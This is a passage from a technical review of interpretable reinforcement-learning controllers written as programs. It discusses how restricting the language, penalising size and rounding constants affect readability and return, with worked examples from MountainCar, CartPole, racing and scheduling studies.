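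Single-variable tests work well when the thresholds mean something separately. Verma and colleagues print a MountainCar program that looks like this with the sensors named:

```
if position < 0.2498 and velocity > 0.0035: action 0
else: action 2
```

This program is so easy to read that a mistake stands out. In Gymnasium's numbering, action 0 accelerates the car left and action 2 accelerates it right. As printed, the program pushes left when the car is moving right, so the car could hardly build up a swing. The program makes sense if the second comparison is reversed, so the printed version probably has an error. A reversed sign in the nine-constant MountainCar program would be much harder to spot.

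According to Kohler and colleagues, earlier user studies found decision trees easier to understand than models that involve equations, such as linear formulas, oblique trees and neural networks. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) ran a small study on controllers, reported in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*. They gave 15 people three policies for CartPole: a tree of single-variable tests, a rule list, and a neural network simplified so that people could do the calculations. Participants worked out each policy's action in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was.

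People rated both the tree and the rule list higher than the network, and finished faster with them. The differences were statistically significant even with 15 people. Those who saw the full network afterwards said they would have given up on it. But Silva and colleagues based their conclusions on the ratings and times, not on how many actions people got right. The three policies also came from separate training runs, so they may have differed in behavior as well as form. The study is good evidence that people find it slow and unpleasant to add up weighted quantities by hand, but weaker evidence that they understand a tree better. It also didn't include a small, sparse oblique tree.

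### One policy in two languages

Separating the effect of the language from that of the policy would require writing one policy in two languages and giving each version to different readers. No study of control programs seems to have done this, although a small one could easily have been missed. Krishnan and colleagues remark that researchers have paid much more attention to how to learn game strategies than to how well players understand the learned strategies.

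The closest case comes from computer security, where a "policy" is a set of rules about who may access which data. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) reports a test in which 41 people examined policies as raw JSON, a common data format, and with summaries written by a software tool. When asked to describe all the outside access that a policy allowed, 29 people answered correctly with the JSON, and all 41 did with the summaries. The average time fell from 147 to 108 seconds. Everyone worked in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement, and the summaries aren't programs that a computer could run. Still, the result suggests that people can misread rules in one notation that they would understand in another.

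A similar experiment with controllers would be easy to run. Researchers could translate a MicroRTS program into ordinary Python that spells out which commands each unit skips and which orders take priority. If readers understood the Python version better despite its extra length, the likely reason would be that the original leaves those rules unstated.

### What a narrower language costs

If one language is part of another, the best program in the smaller language can't beat the best program in the larger one. But the synthesizer rarely finds the best program, and it is more likely to find a good one when there are fewer bad ones to try. Restricting the language can therefore raise or lower the return in practice.

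Verma and colleagues' experiments show both effects. Their full language allows any combination of constants, operators, peeks and folds. They normally narrow it with a sketch, their term for a smaller grammar in which every program is either one PID controller or several with if-else tests to choose between them. They also tried a still smaller language that drops if-else from the sketch. The table gives average lap times, in minutes and seconds, on an easier track and a harder one.

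| What the synthesizer had | CG-Speedway-1 (easier) | Aalborg (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Full language, no sketch | no lap | no lap |
| Sketch with if-else | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Sketch without if-else | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Sketch with if-else, no input augmentation | no lap | no lap |
| Sketch with if-else, no network to imitate | 2:07.09 | no lap |
| Neural network instead of a program | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |

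The full language contains every program that the sketch allows, including the ones that finished the race, but in twelve hours of searching it, the synthesizer found none that could complete a lap. The search succeeded with the sketch because the sketch ruled out a huge number of useless programs.

Removing if-else from the language had little effect. On the easier track, the program without it was 0.04 seconds slower, and Verma and colleagues treat any difference under a second as a tie. This may be because the `if` in the acceleration program for that track only raises the target engine speed from 0.60 to 0.64 when the car is within 0.0001 of the centre line, on a scale where the track runs from −1 to 1. On the harder track, the program without branches was about 6 seconds, or 4%, slower. A reader might well accept that slowdown to have a program with one formula instead of two.

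The other two failures in the table come from the search, and can occur even with a well-chosen language. Input augmentation means querying the neural network, as VIPER does, for the action it would take in the situations the program reaches. Without it, the program never learns to recover from its own mistakes.

The best programs were 13% slower than the neural network on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one, but they did better in conditions they hadn't trained for. They finished the race on four unfamiliar tracks, while the network crashed on all four. When two important sensors failed half the time on the easier track, the program drove 1,976 metres and the network 21. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the sketch, which keeps the steering smooth. A slower car is also less likely to crash, so the language may be only part of the reason.

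These results date from 2018 and depend on how that search worked. A language model that writes Python, as in the experiments of Ahmed and colleagues, uses a far larger language and still produces working controllers. Because it was trained on so much human code, it doesn't try most of the useless programs. For such a synthesizer, the main reason to restrict the language may be to help the reader.

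The scheduling language also limited performance less than one might expect. On problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, its programs produced schedules that were on average 9.1% longer than the best known. Schedules from a neural network that chose between the same five rules were 17.0% longer, and those from the best single rule for each problem were 17.7% longer. The language can't explain the gap between the programs and the network, since both had the same observations and actions. *Scheduling That Speaks* attributes the gap to the reward coming only at the end of an episode, which makes the network hard to train.

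The language may have put the programs at a disadvantage against methods that choose operations directly. One neural method, which generates 512 schedules and keeps the best, was only 6.5% over on the same problems. On the largest problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, the programs again did better, at 1.0% over compared with 2.1% for the neural method. But the synthesizer ran separately on each problem, so a planner checking its work would have to read a new program each time.

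How much single-variable tests reduce performance depends on the task and on how the tests are produced. Silva and colleagues first trained trees with soft tests on weighted sums of variables, then converted each test into a hard test of one variable.

| Task | Tree before conversion | Tree after conversion | Rule list before | Rule list after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 414.4 |
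| LunarLander | 97.9 | −88 | 84.5 | −78.4 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 | −32.3 | −39.8 |
| StarCraft II mini-game | 6.6 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 0.7 |

In CartPole, the tree performed almost as well after the conversion. In LunarLander, where the controller has to land a spacecraft, the conversion ruined the tree's performance. But these results overstate how much single-variable tests hurt performance, because the conversion changed two things at once and came after training, when the tree could no longer adapt.

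Trees with single-variable tests can land the spacecraft much better if the learner fits them in that form from the start. Hu and colleagues compared VIPER, which does this, with DiPRL, giving both a maximum depth of 6. In LunarLander, VIPER's trees averaged 164, DiPRL's weighted-sum chains 260, and a neural network 283. In MountainCar, the trees did better than the chains, averaging −97 against −111, and about matched the network's −99. The form of the tests isn't the only difference between the methods, because VIPER imitates a trained network and DiPRL learns from the reward alone, but the MountainCar result shows that weighted sums aren't better for every task.

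Kohler and colleagues made a broader comparison, using the same imitation procedure to distill networks into linear policies, single-variable trees, oblique trees and small neural networks of various sizes. They compared each policy's return with their two proxies, inference time and program size. No kind of policy was best in every environment. By either proxy, a small network gave the best trade-off in LunarLander, and a tree gave the best in Pong, where only fairly simple policies won. In the submarine game Seaquest, whose state has 180 numbers, none reached the score that counted as solving the game.

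A designer can't simply adopt these winners, because the proxies count a multiplication as little work, and Silva and colleagues' study suggests that it is more work for a person than for a computer. For LunarLander, a designer who cares about readers might therefore choose a tree with a somewhat lower return over the small network that scores better on the proxies.

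## Do penalties on length and depth give more readable programs, and what return do they give up?

Penalties on size can make programs shorter, but no study of controllers seems to have tested whether readers understand the shorter programs better. Programs lose no return when the removed code did nothing useful, but they can lose most of it when the size limit is too tight for the task.

Even a good language allows many programs for the same task. With each command on its own line, the short FourCorners program takes five lines, while the one Bashir and colleagues showed to readers, which was found by a hill-climbing search, takes twelve. If both mark all four corners, a search that scores programs by return alone ranks them equally. In genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutating and combining them, programs also tend to grow during the search. *Unveiling the Decision-Making Process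 in Reinforcement Learning with Genetic Programming* (2024) describes bloat control, which limits this growth, as important for keeping programs interpretable and concise.

### Ways to favour small programs

The simplest method is to rank programs by their return minus a charge for size:

$$J = R - \lambda \cdot \text{size}$$

Here *R* is the average return and λ is the price of one unit of size, such as a line. Suppose a search has found three programs for the same task:

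| Program | Lines | Return | *J* at λ = 0.2 | *J* at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 240 | 238 | 230 |
| B | 50 | 260 | 250 | 210 |
| C | 30 | 245 | 239 | 215 |

The search chooses B at the lower penalty and A at the higher one. The choice changes at λ = 0.5, because B earns 20 more points than A but has 40 more lines. A sensible λ depends on the scale of the rewards. In Karel's StairClimber task, where the reward for reaching the marker is 1, a penalty of 1 per line would be too high. The five-line program that solves the task would score 1 − 5 = −4, lower than a program with a single useless line, which would score −1.

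No value of λ selects program C. Yet someone with time to read 30 lines but not 50 might well want it, because its return is higher than A's. One can avoid this problem by keeping a front, the set of programs that no other program beats on both size and return. A, B and C are all on the front, so a person can compare them before choosing.

A hard cap on length is easier to explain than a penalty. With a cap of 30 lines, the search chooses C. But a cap doesn't reward programs for being shorter than the limit, so a 30-line program beats a 10-line one even if its return is only 0.01 points higher.

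Verma and colleagues limited their racing programs to five nested `if` statements, and when two programs had lap times within a second of each other, they kept the one with fewer. They chose a second because different starting positions in the simulator can change a lap time by that much. But a search that applies such a rule at every step can lose almost a second each time. Comparing each candidate with the fastest program so far would prevent these losses from adding up.

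On the easier track, the program without any `if` was only 0.04 seconds slower, so the tie-break should have favoured it, but the paper still presents the version with the `if` as its main result. The rule presumably compared only candidates from the same search, and the two programs came from separate searches. Applying the rule again to the finished programs would have removed a branch with almost no loss of speed.

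A margin like this matters because a small penalty can get lost in the noise. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, breed lists of rules and charge for every test in them. They score each candidate on five episodes and also keep an archive, which stores the best list found for each number of rules and each range of average thresholds. In MountainCar their best list had seven tests. With the quantities and actions named, it reads:

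```
if velocity > 0: right
elif position > 0.30 and position < 0.60 and velocity > -0.07: left
elif position > 0.30: right
elif position < 0.60: left
elif velocity > -0.03: right
else: left
```

The last two lines can never run, because any position that isn't above 0.30 is below 0.60. The third line would run only if the car were rolling left at top speed high on the right-hand slope, where it can't pick up that much speed. In practice, the list pushes the car right if it is moving right and pushes it left otherwise, so one test could replace all seven.

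The list for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing its tip up to a target height, also has seven tests, but only two matter. One rule requires the sine of an angle to be below −4, which is impossible. Another contains the same test twice, and the last chooses the same action as the default.

The search was probably too short, and the penalty too small, to remove these tests. The MountainCar search stopped after seven generations, and a CartPole program with two tests and the maximum return of 500 still had a fitness only slightly below 500. If returns have a standard deviation of 20, the difference between two five-episode averages has a standard error of about 13 points, so chance differences would be much larger than the penalty avoided by removing six tests. Raising λ, running more episodes or breaking ties in favour of the shorter list would all help remove unnecessary tests.

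### Growing a tree only when it pays

A penalty can also act while a tree is growing. Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, start with a single leaf, so the controller takes the same action everywhere, and add a test only if it should raise the return enough. They tried this on RobotNav, where a robot must reach a goal without hitting obstacles.

Each leaf keeps a running estimate, *Q(a)*, of the return to expect after each action *a*. For every test that could split the leaf, it also keeps estimates for the two leaves that would result. The estimated gain from a split is

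$$v\left[v_l\left(\max_a Q_l(a) - Q(a_t)\right) + v_r\left(\max_a Q_r(a) - Q(a_t)\right)\right],$$

where *v* is the share of time the robot spends in the leaf, *v_l* and *v_r* are the shares of that time on the two sides of the test, and *a_t* is the action it has just taken.

Suppose moving towards the goal has an estimated value of 10 in a leaf, and a test divides the robot's time there equally. On the left, moving towards the goal is worth 14, and on the right it is worth 6 but is still the best action. The gain is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, as it should be, because the robot would do the same thing on both sides. Now suppose sidestepping is worth 9 on the right. The average improvement within the leaf becomes 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and if the robot spends 40% of its time in this leaf, the gain is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6.

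The algorithm adds the test if the gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls by 0.01% at every step without a split and returns to its starting value after each split. An older algorithm, the Pyeatt method, splits a leaf when recent changes in the leaf's estimates seem to come from two different distributions. This method would probably split the leaf in both examples, although the split in the first doesn't improve the policy.

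Roth and colleagues trained ten trees with the Pyeatt method and ten with each of two settings of their own method, one chosen for high return and the other for small trees. A return closer to zero is better.

| Method | Average nodes | Average return | Standard deviation of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyeatt method | 194.2 | −75.7 | 59.1 |
| Conservative Q-Improvement, for return | 20.2 | −18.6 | 0.5 |
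| Conservative Q-Improvement, for size | 7 | −27.2 | 26.5 |

The trees with about 20 nodes were far smaller than the Pyeatt trees and had much higher returns. Cutting them to seven nodes barely lowered the return in nine of ten runs, which averaged −18.8. In the tenth run the method failed to learn a good policy, with a return of about −103, inferred from the averages. Someone able to do several runs could discard the failure and keep a seven-node tree.

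The length of training largely determined the size of the small trees. Their threshold started at 10 million and fell by 0.01% per step, which brings it to 1 after about 161,000 steps. If a useful split is worth roughly 1, each split takes about that long, so 500,000 steps of training leave time for three splits, which make exactly seven nodes. All ten trees had seven. A starting threshold above 100 million would leave time for only two splits, and at those settings the return dropped below −100. Roth and colleagues note that longer training would avoid this drop.

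A small tree does not guarantee a good policy. When the Pyeatt method was forced to produce trees of about 20 nodes, its return fell to about −103. The paper's own method produced successful trees of the same size, so the way the Pyeatt method chose its tests must have caused the failure.

### What counts as size

A penalty can reduce only the kinds of complexity it counts, and programs can become more complex in other ways. Verma and colleagues counted `if` statements, but their grammar allows a single condition to weigh the latest readings of all 29 sensors, and several such conditions can be joined with "and" or "or". A program with one `if` could therefore contain dozens of constants.

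*Scheduling That Speaks* limits depth to 4, so a reader passes at most four tests before reaching a scheduling rule. That sounds modest, but a full program of this depth has 15 tests and 16 endings. Each test has six constants, which makes 90 in all. If the limit applies to indentation, one can also satisfy it by flattening the program. Take this fragment:

```
if a:
    if b: left
    else: right
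else: stop
```

It has the same behaviour as a version with less indentation:

```
if a and b: left
elif a: right
else: stop
```

The flat version also has fewer lines, but its second condition is misleading on its own. It applies only when *a* is true and *b* is false, and the reader has to work out the part about *b* from the line above. Long lists of rules require more of this effort, which a count of tests doesn't include. In the MountainCar list, the fourth rule seems to push the car left almost everywhere, and the reader has to remember the three rules above it to see when it applies.

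Penalizing the number of lines favors programs that pack more into each line. Penalizing the number of operations, variables and constants would be fairer, because putting two calculations on the same line would no longer reduce the penalty. Either penalty can still discourage helpful additions, such as named intermediate variables.

This matters most when a language model writes the program, since it can use comments, names and long expressions freely. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) uses a length penalty in such a search, though its programs detect events in records of simulated physics, such as a ball bouncing, and aren't controllers. Each program's score is the sum of two measures of how informative its detections are, minus penalties for length and running time.

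Memery and Subr's candidates averaged 82, 117 and 137 lines in three simulators. Every search used the penalty, so these figures don't show how much longer the programs would have been without it. The penalty didn't remove all the unnecessary code. The bounce detector they print begins by collecting all the moving objects in a list that no later line uses. The next comment describes a step that groups the moving objects, but the code groups all the objects. A reader could misunderstand the program by trusting the comment, or lose time looking for the list's purpose.

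### Do readers find shorter programs easier?

The most direct evidence on controllers comes from the five Karel programs in Bashir and colleagues' study. The line counts are theirs.

| Task | Lines | Average rating (1 to 5) | Picked the right video |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 5 | 4.25 | 75% |
| Maze | 7 | 4.03 | 69% |
| FourCorners | 12 | 2.94 | 56% |
| Seeder | 12 | 2.53 | 66% |
| TopOff | 14 | 3.09 | 31% |

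Shorter programs tended to get higher average ratings (correlation with length −0.89) and more correct video answers (−0.82). But there are only five programs, and each solves a different task, so the differences could come from the tasks instead of the length.

Length also explains the individual ratings poorly. Readers rated the longest program above both 12-line programs, and they rated those two significantly differently. The longer programs also contain more deeply nested loops and some very odd code that would confuse people in a program of any length. The Seeder program, which should put a marker in every cell, includes a command to pick one up, and it reaches that command only in cells with no marker. It also makes the robot move ten times in a row in a grid eight cells wide.

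A better test would keep the task fixed. Researchers could show the 12-line FourCorners program to one group of readers and the five-line program to another, then ask both groups where the robot will go from several starting cells. The programs might take different routes, so length wouldn't be the only difference. The padded MicroRTS programs come closer to isolating length, and readers rated them lower than the originals. But their extra lines do nothing, so they are better evidence about dead code than about the length of working code.

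People take longer to answer questions about longer rule sets, but the r,ules in that research weren't controllers. Roth and colleagues assume that smaller trees are more interpretable. They cite chess experts who struggled to follow a program's very complex decision tree, and research in which people preferred simpler explanations, though that doesn't show that people understood them better. This evidence is a good reason to avoid a tree with 194 nodes, but it is little help in judging whether seven nodes are much better than 20.

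The contest entries in C show that short code can be almost impossible to read. The entry that sorts the letters of a string puts the whole procedure into the condition of one `while` loop with an empty body. The clear version is four times as long and has a named function, a variable called `temp` and a comment that explains the swap. Bashir and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe programs and then rebuild them from the descriptions. It succeeded with all ten clear programs and failed with all ten contest entries for the same problems.

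Bashir and colleagues assumed a score of 1 for the clear C programs and 0 for the contest entries, rather than asking people to rate them. That seems fair, since the contest rewards unreadable code. The comparison is less relevant to a small DSL like Karel, because the contestants set out to baffle people and Karel's grammar wouldn't let a synthesizer hide a calculation inside a condition. A plain line count is riskier in Python, which would allow this.

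Even a very short program can be misread by the people who created it. The CartPole program of Shahnazari and colleagues has only two tests. It pushes the cart right if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its angular speed is above −0.30, and otherwise pushes left. They explain that it pushes right when the angular speed is positive, but the second test also accepts negative speeds above −0.30, when the pole is swinging the other way.

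### What a smaller program costs

A penalty reduces return very little as long as it removes parts that hardly affect behaviour. Six of the seven tests in the MountainCar list could be removed without lowering the return. Simple tasks also need very little code, as the two-test CartPole program shows.

A weak baseline can make a small program look better than it is. Shahnazari and colleagues report an average of −88.7 for their MountainCar list and −108.2 for a neural network. The network's score comes from the point in training when it passed −110, the usual standard for solving the task. Verma and colleagues' network reached −84.7. So the small program did well, but it probably doesn't outperform a fully trained network.

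Below a certain size, the return starts to fall quickly. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017) charts the trade-off between complexity and fitness for formulas that balance a pole on a cart. The chart combines the best formulas from ten runs, with complexity scores from 1 to 15. Formulas with a complexity below 5 did significantly worse than a neural network, which had a fitness of −27.1 (higher is better). An engineer with such a chart can start reading at about 5 and move to a more complex formula only if the gain seems worth it.

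In the same experiments, how much return a small program gave up depended on how the search judged it. One search tested each formula in a learned model of the cart and pole, and the other rewarded formulas for copying the network's actions. On the true system, formulas from the first search did better at almost every complexity. A small formula can't copy everything the network does, so one rewarded for copying probably uses some of its few terms on situations where the choice of action hardly matters. VIPER addresses the same problem by giving more weight to states where a bad action would lose more return.

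Badly fitted constants can also make a small program look worse than it needs to be. Verma and colleagues tried choosing constants for three simple tasks with a solver for logical constraints and with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier tries to guess which values to try next.

| Task | Neural network | Program, constraint solver | Program, Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
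| CartPole (maximum 200) | 197.5 | 183.2 | 143.2 |
| MountainCar | −84.7 | −108.1 | −143.9 |
| Acrobot | −63.2 | −84.2 | −127.2 |

The programs they print for these tasks each have just one `if`. In every task, the gap between the two fitting methods is larger than the gap between the better program and the network. Someone who tried only Bayesian optimization might blame the program's small size for a loss that better constants could mostly prevent.

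A tight limit becomes expensive when the task really does call for different actions in many different situations. On the harder racing track, for instance, the ban on `if` statements cost Verma and colleagues about 6 seconds a lap. *Scheduling That Speaks* gives a theoretical version of this argument. It proves that the best program of depth *d* falls short of the best possible policy by at most

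$$\frac{L_V + L_Q}{1-\gamma}\,c^{\,d}.$$

The constants *L_V* and *L_Q* measure how sharply the values of states and actions can change between nearby states. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The number *c*, also below 1, measures how much each test shrinks a region of states. After *d* tests, the program uses one action for all the states in a region, which does less harm when the region is smaller.

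If *c* is 0.8, for example, going from depth 4 to depth 8 reduces the last factor from 0.41 to 0.17, but the number of endings could rise from 16 to 256, which is far too many for most readers. Each extra level improves the bound by less than the one before and can double the amount to read.

The theorem gives only a maximum for the return lost to a depth limit of 4, not the actual loss, and it concerns the best program of that depth, which the search may not find. It also assumes that every test narrows the region in all directions by a fixed factor. That is a strong assumption with five quantities, because halving one side of a five-dimensional cube leaves the longest diagonal at 92% of its former length, and halving four different sides still leaves it at 63%. The experiments all use a limit of 4, taken from earlier work, so they don't measure the loss either.

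A limit on size can even raise the return by leaving fewer programs to search, as a narrower language does. In Karel, lengthening the body of a single `while` loop from four actions to ten raises the number of possible programs from 6,250 to almost 98 million. But a penalty on length can also hinder the search. Half of the StairClimber loop would earn no reward, so a search that adds one line at a time would be penalized for each new line before the return improved, and a large penalty could stop it early.

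The other reason is overfitting, which happens when a policy learns peculiarities of its training conditions that don't hold elsewhere. A small program can encode fewer of them. Verma and colleagues think their sketch reduced overfitting, which would help explain why their programs did better than the network on unfamiliar tracks. The programs steered much more smoothly, with a standard deviation in steering of 0.13 against the network's 0.60 on the easier track and 0.25 against 0.90 on the harder one. But the sketch also required every program to use PID controllers, and that may have mattered more than size.

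Roth and colleagues' small trees also earned higher returns than the large ones, but the two algorithms chose their tests differently, and the evaluation used the same environment as the training. Checking for overfitting properly would require running the same synthesizer several times with and without a length penalty, then racing all the programs on the training track and new ones. If the penalized programs were slower on the training track but faster on new ones, the penalty would have prevented overfitting.

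## Can the constants in a program be rounded without harming control?

Constants can often be rounded without harming control, provided that each keeps the precision its input requires and someone tests the rounded program. The support for this is mostly arithmetic. No published experiment seems to have rounded only the constants of control programs and compared the returns, although one could easily have been missed.

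Size penalties usually don't discourage long constants. In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, each constant adds 1 to a formula's complexity, however many digits it has. *Evolutionary learning of interpretable decision trees* (Custode and Iacca, 2020) uses a measure in which each constant adds 0.2. Replacing 22.592 with 23 doesn't reduce complexity by either measure, so someone who wants rounder constants has to ask for them separately.

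### Where long constants come from

*Can You Improve My Code?* (Abdollahi, Ameen and colleagues, 2023) tests POLIS, a system that improves human-written control programs one line at a time, on programs that 27 people wrote for two games. When POLIS tries a new line that contains a number, it uses Bayesian optimization to find the value that makes the program agree most often with a neural network in 400 recorded states, where the choice of action matters most. Only the 20 candidates with the best agreement go on to play the game, and round numbers have no advantage at any stage.

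*Program Optimization with Local Search* (Abdollahi, 2022) prints one of the improved programs, which drives a car on a three-lane highway. The program contains the test `o[1] < 7.9317`, where `o[1]` is the car's position across the road and the lanes are at 0, 4 and 8. Abdollahi edited the program lightly for readability but left this number unchanged. The exact value probably doesn't matter. The program reaches the test only when the car has exactly the same position across the road as the nearest other car. If both cars are in the middle of a lane, any threshold above 4 and up to 8 leads to the same action. The example program that participants saw at the start used 8.

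Verma and colleagues found that Bayesian optimization gets stuck more easily when a task offers little variety in its actions, probably because most small changes to a constant then don't change any action. This makes the constants harder to fit but easier to round.

### How far rounding can move a score

The MountainCar policy is a harder case than a single threshold because its nine constants work together. Kohler and colleagues print them with at most three decimals, so they have presumably rounded them once already. The score for accelerating left is

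$$0.575 + 0.969 \times \text{position} - 30.830 \times \text{velocity}.$$

In general, suppose a score has an offset *b* and a weight *wᵢ* on each input *sᵢ*. If rounding changes these by Δ*b* and Δ*wᵢ*, the score moves by at most

$$|\Delta b| + \sum_i |\Delta w_i| \cdot \max|s_i|.$$

Position runs from −1.2 to 0.6 and velocity from −0.07 to 0.07. Rounding the constants in the first score to one decimal place gives 0.6, 1.0 and −30.8, which changes the score by at most 0.025 + 0.031 × 1.2 + 0.030 × 0.07, or about 0.064. By the same calculation, the score for doing nothing changes by at most 0.037 and the score for accelerating right by at most 0.093.

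Rounding can't change the program's action in any state where the highest score exceeds each of the others by more than the sum of their two error bounds. For a car at rest at −0.5, the score for accelerating right is about 0.35 higher than the score for accelerating left, and the two bounds sum to 0.16, so rounding can't change the action. The action may change in states where the two highest scores are nearly equal, but there are few of them. Rounding to one decimal moves the velocity at which the program switches between left and right by less than 0.003, about 2% of the velocity range.

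Whole numbers are riskier. Changing −30.830 to −31 adds only 0.012 to the possible error in the first score, while changing the offset from 0.575 to 1 adds 0.425. The velocity weight looks like the number that most needs its decimals, but the program multiplies it by at most 0.07, which shrinks any error. For the same effect on the score, one can round a velocity weight about 17 times as coarsely as a position weight. It makes sense to use whole numbers for the velocity weights and one decimal for everything else:

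```
left    =  0.6 +     position - 31*velocity
nothing = -0.6 - 0.2*position + 23*velocity
right   =  0.1 - 0.8*position +  8*velocity
```

Giving the program velocity as a fraction of top speed would also help. Its three velocity weights would then be about −2.2, 1.6 and 0.6, so they would need the same precision as the other constants, and a reader could easily see how much velocity counts compared with position.

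### What a changed action costs

The bound identifies states where the action might change, but it doesn't measure how much a change would harm control. A different action takes the car to a state that the original program might never have reached, and the rounded program's action there may also be poor.

A reader can follow this by hand using Gymnasium's equations of motion. Suppose the car has rolled back up the left-hand slope and come to rest at −0.97. The table gives the number of significant digits in each version's constants and the number of steps the car then takes to reach the flag from there.

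| Version | Score for accelerating left | Digits in all constants | Steps to the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.575 + 0.969 × position − 30.83 × velocity | 29 | 46 |
| One decimal throughout | 0.6 + position − 30.8 × velocity | 14 | 46 |
| Whole numbers for velocity only | 0.6 + position − 31 × velocity | 11 | 46 |
| Whole numbers throughout | 1 + position − 31 × velocity | 9 | 121 |

The first three versions choose the same action at every step. The fourth, which uses whole numbers, agrees with them for 33 steps, until the car is at position 0.19 and climbing towards the flag. It then starts to push left, while the others push right for another six steps and build up enough speed to get over the top. The fourth version's car stalls short of the flag, rolls back to the left-hand wall and succeeds on its second attempt, so dropping the last two digits adds 75 steps.

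A single wrong push would do little harm. If the car made only the first mistake and then followed the original program, it would arrive after 51 steps. Most of the damage comes from the program repeating the mistake, because its offsets are wrong in every state.

When the car starts from rest at −1.05, slightly higher up the slope, the whole-number version reaches the flag on its first attempt. Its average loss depends on where the car tends to turn round, so measuring it would require many episodes rather than a single starting point.

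### Choosing which way to round

Rounding every constant to the nearest value isn't always best, because errors in different constants can add up or cancel. In MountainCar, the choice between left and right depends on the difference between their position weights, which is −0.763 − 0.969 = −1.732. Rounding both weights to one decimal place gives −0.8 − 1.0 = −1.8, an error of 0.068. Rounding −0.763 to −0.7 instead gives −1.7, which has less than half the error, but it makes the choice between right and doing nothing slightly less accurate.

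Researchers have developed this idea for medical risk scores, where each symptom or test result adds a whole number of points and the total gives a probability of illness or death. These scores predict rather than control, but the rounding problem is similar. The algorithm in *FasterRisk* (2022) starts with fractional coefficients and rounds them one at a time. According to *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023), which uses the same algorithm, each coefficient is rounded to the whole number that best preserves accuracy, even if another is closer to the original value.

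The 2023 method also tries a range of multipliers. It scales the problem by each one, rounds the coefficients, and keeps the multiplier and whole numbers with the smallest prediction error. Controllers that compare scores can use the same trick, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number changes no action. In MountainCar, left beats right when

$$0.521 + 1.732 \times \text{position} - 39.067 \times \text{velocity} > 0.$$

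Dividing by 1.732 and rounding gives

$$\text{position} + 0.3 > 22.6 \times \text{velocity},$$

which is almost exactly the same rule with only two constants.

*CDT* (2020) gives a simple rule for CartPole: push right if three times the pole's angle plus its angular speed is positive, and otherwise push left. The CartPole program that Hu and colleagues print has learned weights of 6.6 on the angle and 2.3 on the angular speed, a ratio of about 2.9, which is close to the 3 in the simple rule. But the simple rule also leaves out the cart's position and speed, so the cart might drift off the track.

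*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) avoids rounding altogether by searching for the best whole numbers directly. It minimizes

$$\text{prediction error} + C_0 \times \text{number of non-zero coefficients}$$

and allows only whole coefficients within a small range, such as −5 to 5. This prevents a common problem with simple rounding, which turns every coefficient between −0.5 and 0.5 into zero. In the whole-number MountainCar program, for instance, the −0.205 disappears, so position no longer affects the score for doing nothing. The direct search can be slow. On an artificial problem with 20 inputs and 50,000 examples, it took 9 minutes to find a good solution and 234 minutes to find the best one.

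There is also a proven upper limit on how much rounding can increase a risk score's prediction error. Such a limit would be much less informative for a controller, because a controller's actions determine which states it faces next, while a risk score's prediction doesn't change the patient's record.

Another option is to round some constants and then re-tune the others to compensate. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* describes a tuning method that would work here, though the paper uses it to improve formulas during the search. The method copies a good formula several times and changes each constant in the copies at random, typically by about 10% of its value. If the best copy performs better than the original, it joins the next generation. To use this method after rounding, one would freeze the rounded constants and vary only the others. A constant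 that is zero stays zero under this method, because 10% of zero is zero.

Some constants are physical limits rather than fitted numbers, so the direction of rounding matters. In Siboni and colleagues' steel-rolling task, 3.4 mm is the most the mill can take off at that point. Rounding it up to 4 would make the controller request passes the mill can't make.

### Searching with round numbers from the start

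A grammar can list the constants that programs may use. The search then tests every program with its final constants, so no later rounding step can make the winning program worse. The MicroRTS grammar given by Bashir and colleagues allows 0 to 10, 15, 20, 25, 50 and 100. The gaps widen as the numbers grow, which suits a game where most constants are counts. The difference between one Barracks and two can decide a match, but a limit of 100 Light units has no effect in practice.

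When Custode and Iacca evolve trees for CartPole, they set the step between possible thresholds separately for each input. The step is 0.5 for the cart's position and speed, and 0.01 for the pole's angle and angular speed. They match the precision to the input's range, since the angle never exceeds 0.418 radians while the position can reach 4.8 metres.

If the position thresholds start at −4.8 and rise by 0.5, though, they include −0.3 and 0.2 but not 0, the centre of the track. The two grids for the pole also skip zero. Whether the pole is leaning right is probably the most natural thing to test in this task, but the closest tests the grammar allows are whether the angle is above −0.008 or 0.002. Starting each grid at zero and working outwards would fix this with no drawback.

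For trees with weighted-sum tests, Custode and Iacca let each constant range from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.001. A test has four weights and a threshold, each with about 2,000 possible values, which makes roughly 32 quadrillion combinations. Single-variable tests, by comparison, have fewer than 300 possible thresholds in total. The finer grid hardly limits the search and does little to help the reader, who still has to read five constants with up to three decimals in each test.

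Description-length methods are more flexible. They favor programs that take fewer symbols or bits to write, so a constant with more digits adds more to the penalty. The simplest version applies the usual size penalty to digits instead of lines. With a penalty of 0.1 points of return per digit, the original MountainCar program loses 2.9 points for its 29 digits, and the version that uses whole numbers only for velocity loses 1.1. The search would choose the shorter version unless it lost more than 1.8 points of return. Using whole numbers throughout would save only another 0.2 points, so even a small loss of return would rule it out.

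The search keeps digits only where they raise the return, so the designer doesn't have to decide in advance which constants need precision. These differences in return are small and hard to measure, since even a hundred episodes per version can leave a standard error of about 3 points.

### A guarantee for a different kind of rounding

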